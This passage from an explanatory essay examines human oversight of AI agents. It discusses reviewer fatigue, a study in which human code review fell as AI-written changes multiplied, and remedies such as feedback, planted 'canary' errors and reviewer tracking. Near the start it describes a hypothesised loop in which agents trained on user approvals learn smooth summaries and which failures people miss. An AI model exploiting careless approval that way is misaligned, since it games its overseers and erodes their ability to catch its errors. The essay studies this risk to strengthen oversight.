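Mitchell and colleagues also think the decline could reinforce itself when developers train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval more likely. It might even learn which failures people don't notice. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed all of it.

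Besides pauses, rotation and regular practice, they propose several other remedies:

- Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent could complete a logical unit of work and present it for review all at once, so that people face fewer requests and see related actions together.
- Employers could track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
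- The person who reviews an agent's work could be someone who doesn't benefit from its approval.

Tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, as its proponents acknowledge. A reviewer who knows that the employer measures reading time can leave the page open without reading it. There is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that adds pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't.

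Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

Some people expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Others partly agree, but argue that an explanation helps only someone with the attention and knowledge to question it. The 2024 meta-analysis partly supports this argument, because explanations made no significant difference there. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although the gain was measured against people working alone.

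The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably pursue the right goals. They reply that nobody has shown this to be possible, and that training on human preferences depends on the same tired raters. They also think some failures are unavoidable in a flexible system whose users want conflicting things. The break-even condition is more favorable to this view than they are, since agents' failures would only have to become rare, not disappear.

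### Twice the code and less review

If human oversight were essential and declining, companies that relied heavily on agents should see more failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

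By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

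These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes, because for every 100 changes in early 2025 there were about 310 by April 2026. Based on the figures above, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more in total, but the number of changes grew much faster.

Human review had declined for all changes, not just AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

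This is evidence against the prediction that less human review quickly leads to visible failures. It doesn't show that people oversaw the agents well, since nobody oversaw about a third of the changes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reversions.

Reversions are also a weak measure of quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to notice a defect before anyone can revert the change that caused it. Suppose 2.5 percent of changes have a serious defect and developers find and revert 80 percent of those. The reversion rate is 2 percent. If the defect rate rises to 4 percent and developers find only half because review is less thorough, the reversion rate is still 2 percent, but the share of changes with an undiscovered defect has quadrupled from 0.5 to 2 percent.

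Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this company, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes in the same analysis. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Their measures also miss security holes that nobody has found yet, failures in customers' systems, and code that will be hard to change in a few years. The data can support little more than their conclusion that quality did not drop suddenly.

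### Feedback, practice and planted errors

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who received little help in becoming better overseers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer had been right. Without that information, people could hardly learn when to trust the AI.

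The studies that provided feedback had better results, at least when the AI also explained its answers. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two when there were explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31), and slightly better when there were both (g = 0.30), though the margin of error for the second estimate includes zero. Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since no study had varied feedback alone. Even so, it suggests that the meta-analysis may underestimate what trained overseers can do.

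The experiment in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also gives some grounds for optimism. People answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly alone and did substantially better with AI, even with a fairly weak model. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer correctly by itself, so they cannot simply have been copying. The researchers attribute this to a skill that includes asking the right questions, checking for errors and relying on the AI only when that is justified. But people may have used hints in the AI's wrong answers, which is different from noticing a mistake in finished work that looks correct.

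It may also help to ask reviewers to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer, which should preserve some of the independence that made the mixed groups of diagnosticians so accurate. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Committing to a view first is different from handing over a case, so the two findings may be compatible, but employers should test the order on their own tasks before imposing it.

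Reviewers get very little feedback on rare errors from ordinary work. If an AI system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer sees 200 cases a week, the reviewer encounters one about every five weeks. Encountering 40 would take nearly four years, and the reviewer might never learn about the ones they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, and doing so would speed this up. An employer could insert 40 errors over a couple of months and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. If a reviewer caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 75 percent, give or take about 13 points. The employer would also have to count how many sound cases the reviewer rejected.

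A test with planted errors would probably overestimate how well reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers who know that errors are common look harder, and planted errors may be more obvious than real ones. The test also measures only how well people catch foreseeable mistakes, because someone has to think of an error before planting it. Employers could make the test more realistic by using actual failures from other systems that neither the reviewers nor their trainers had seen.
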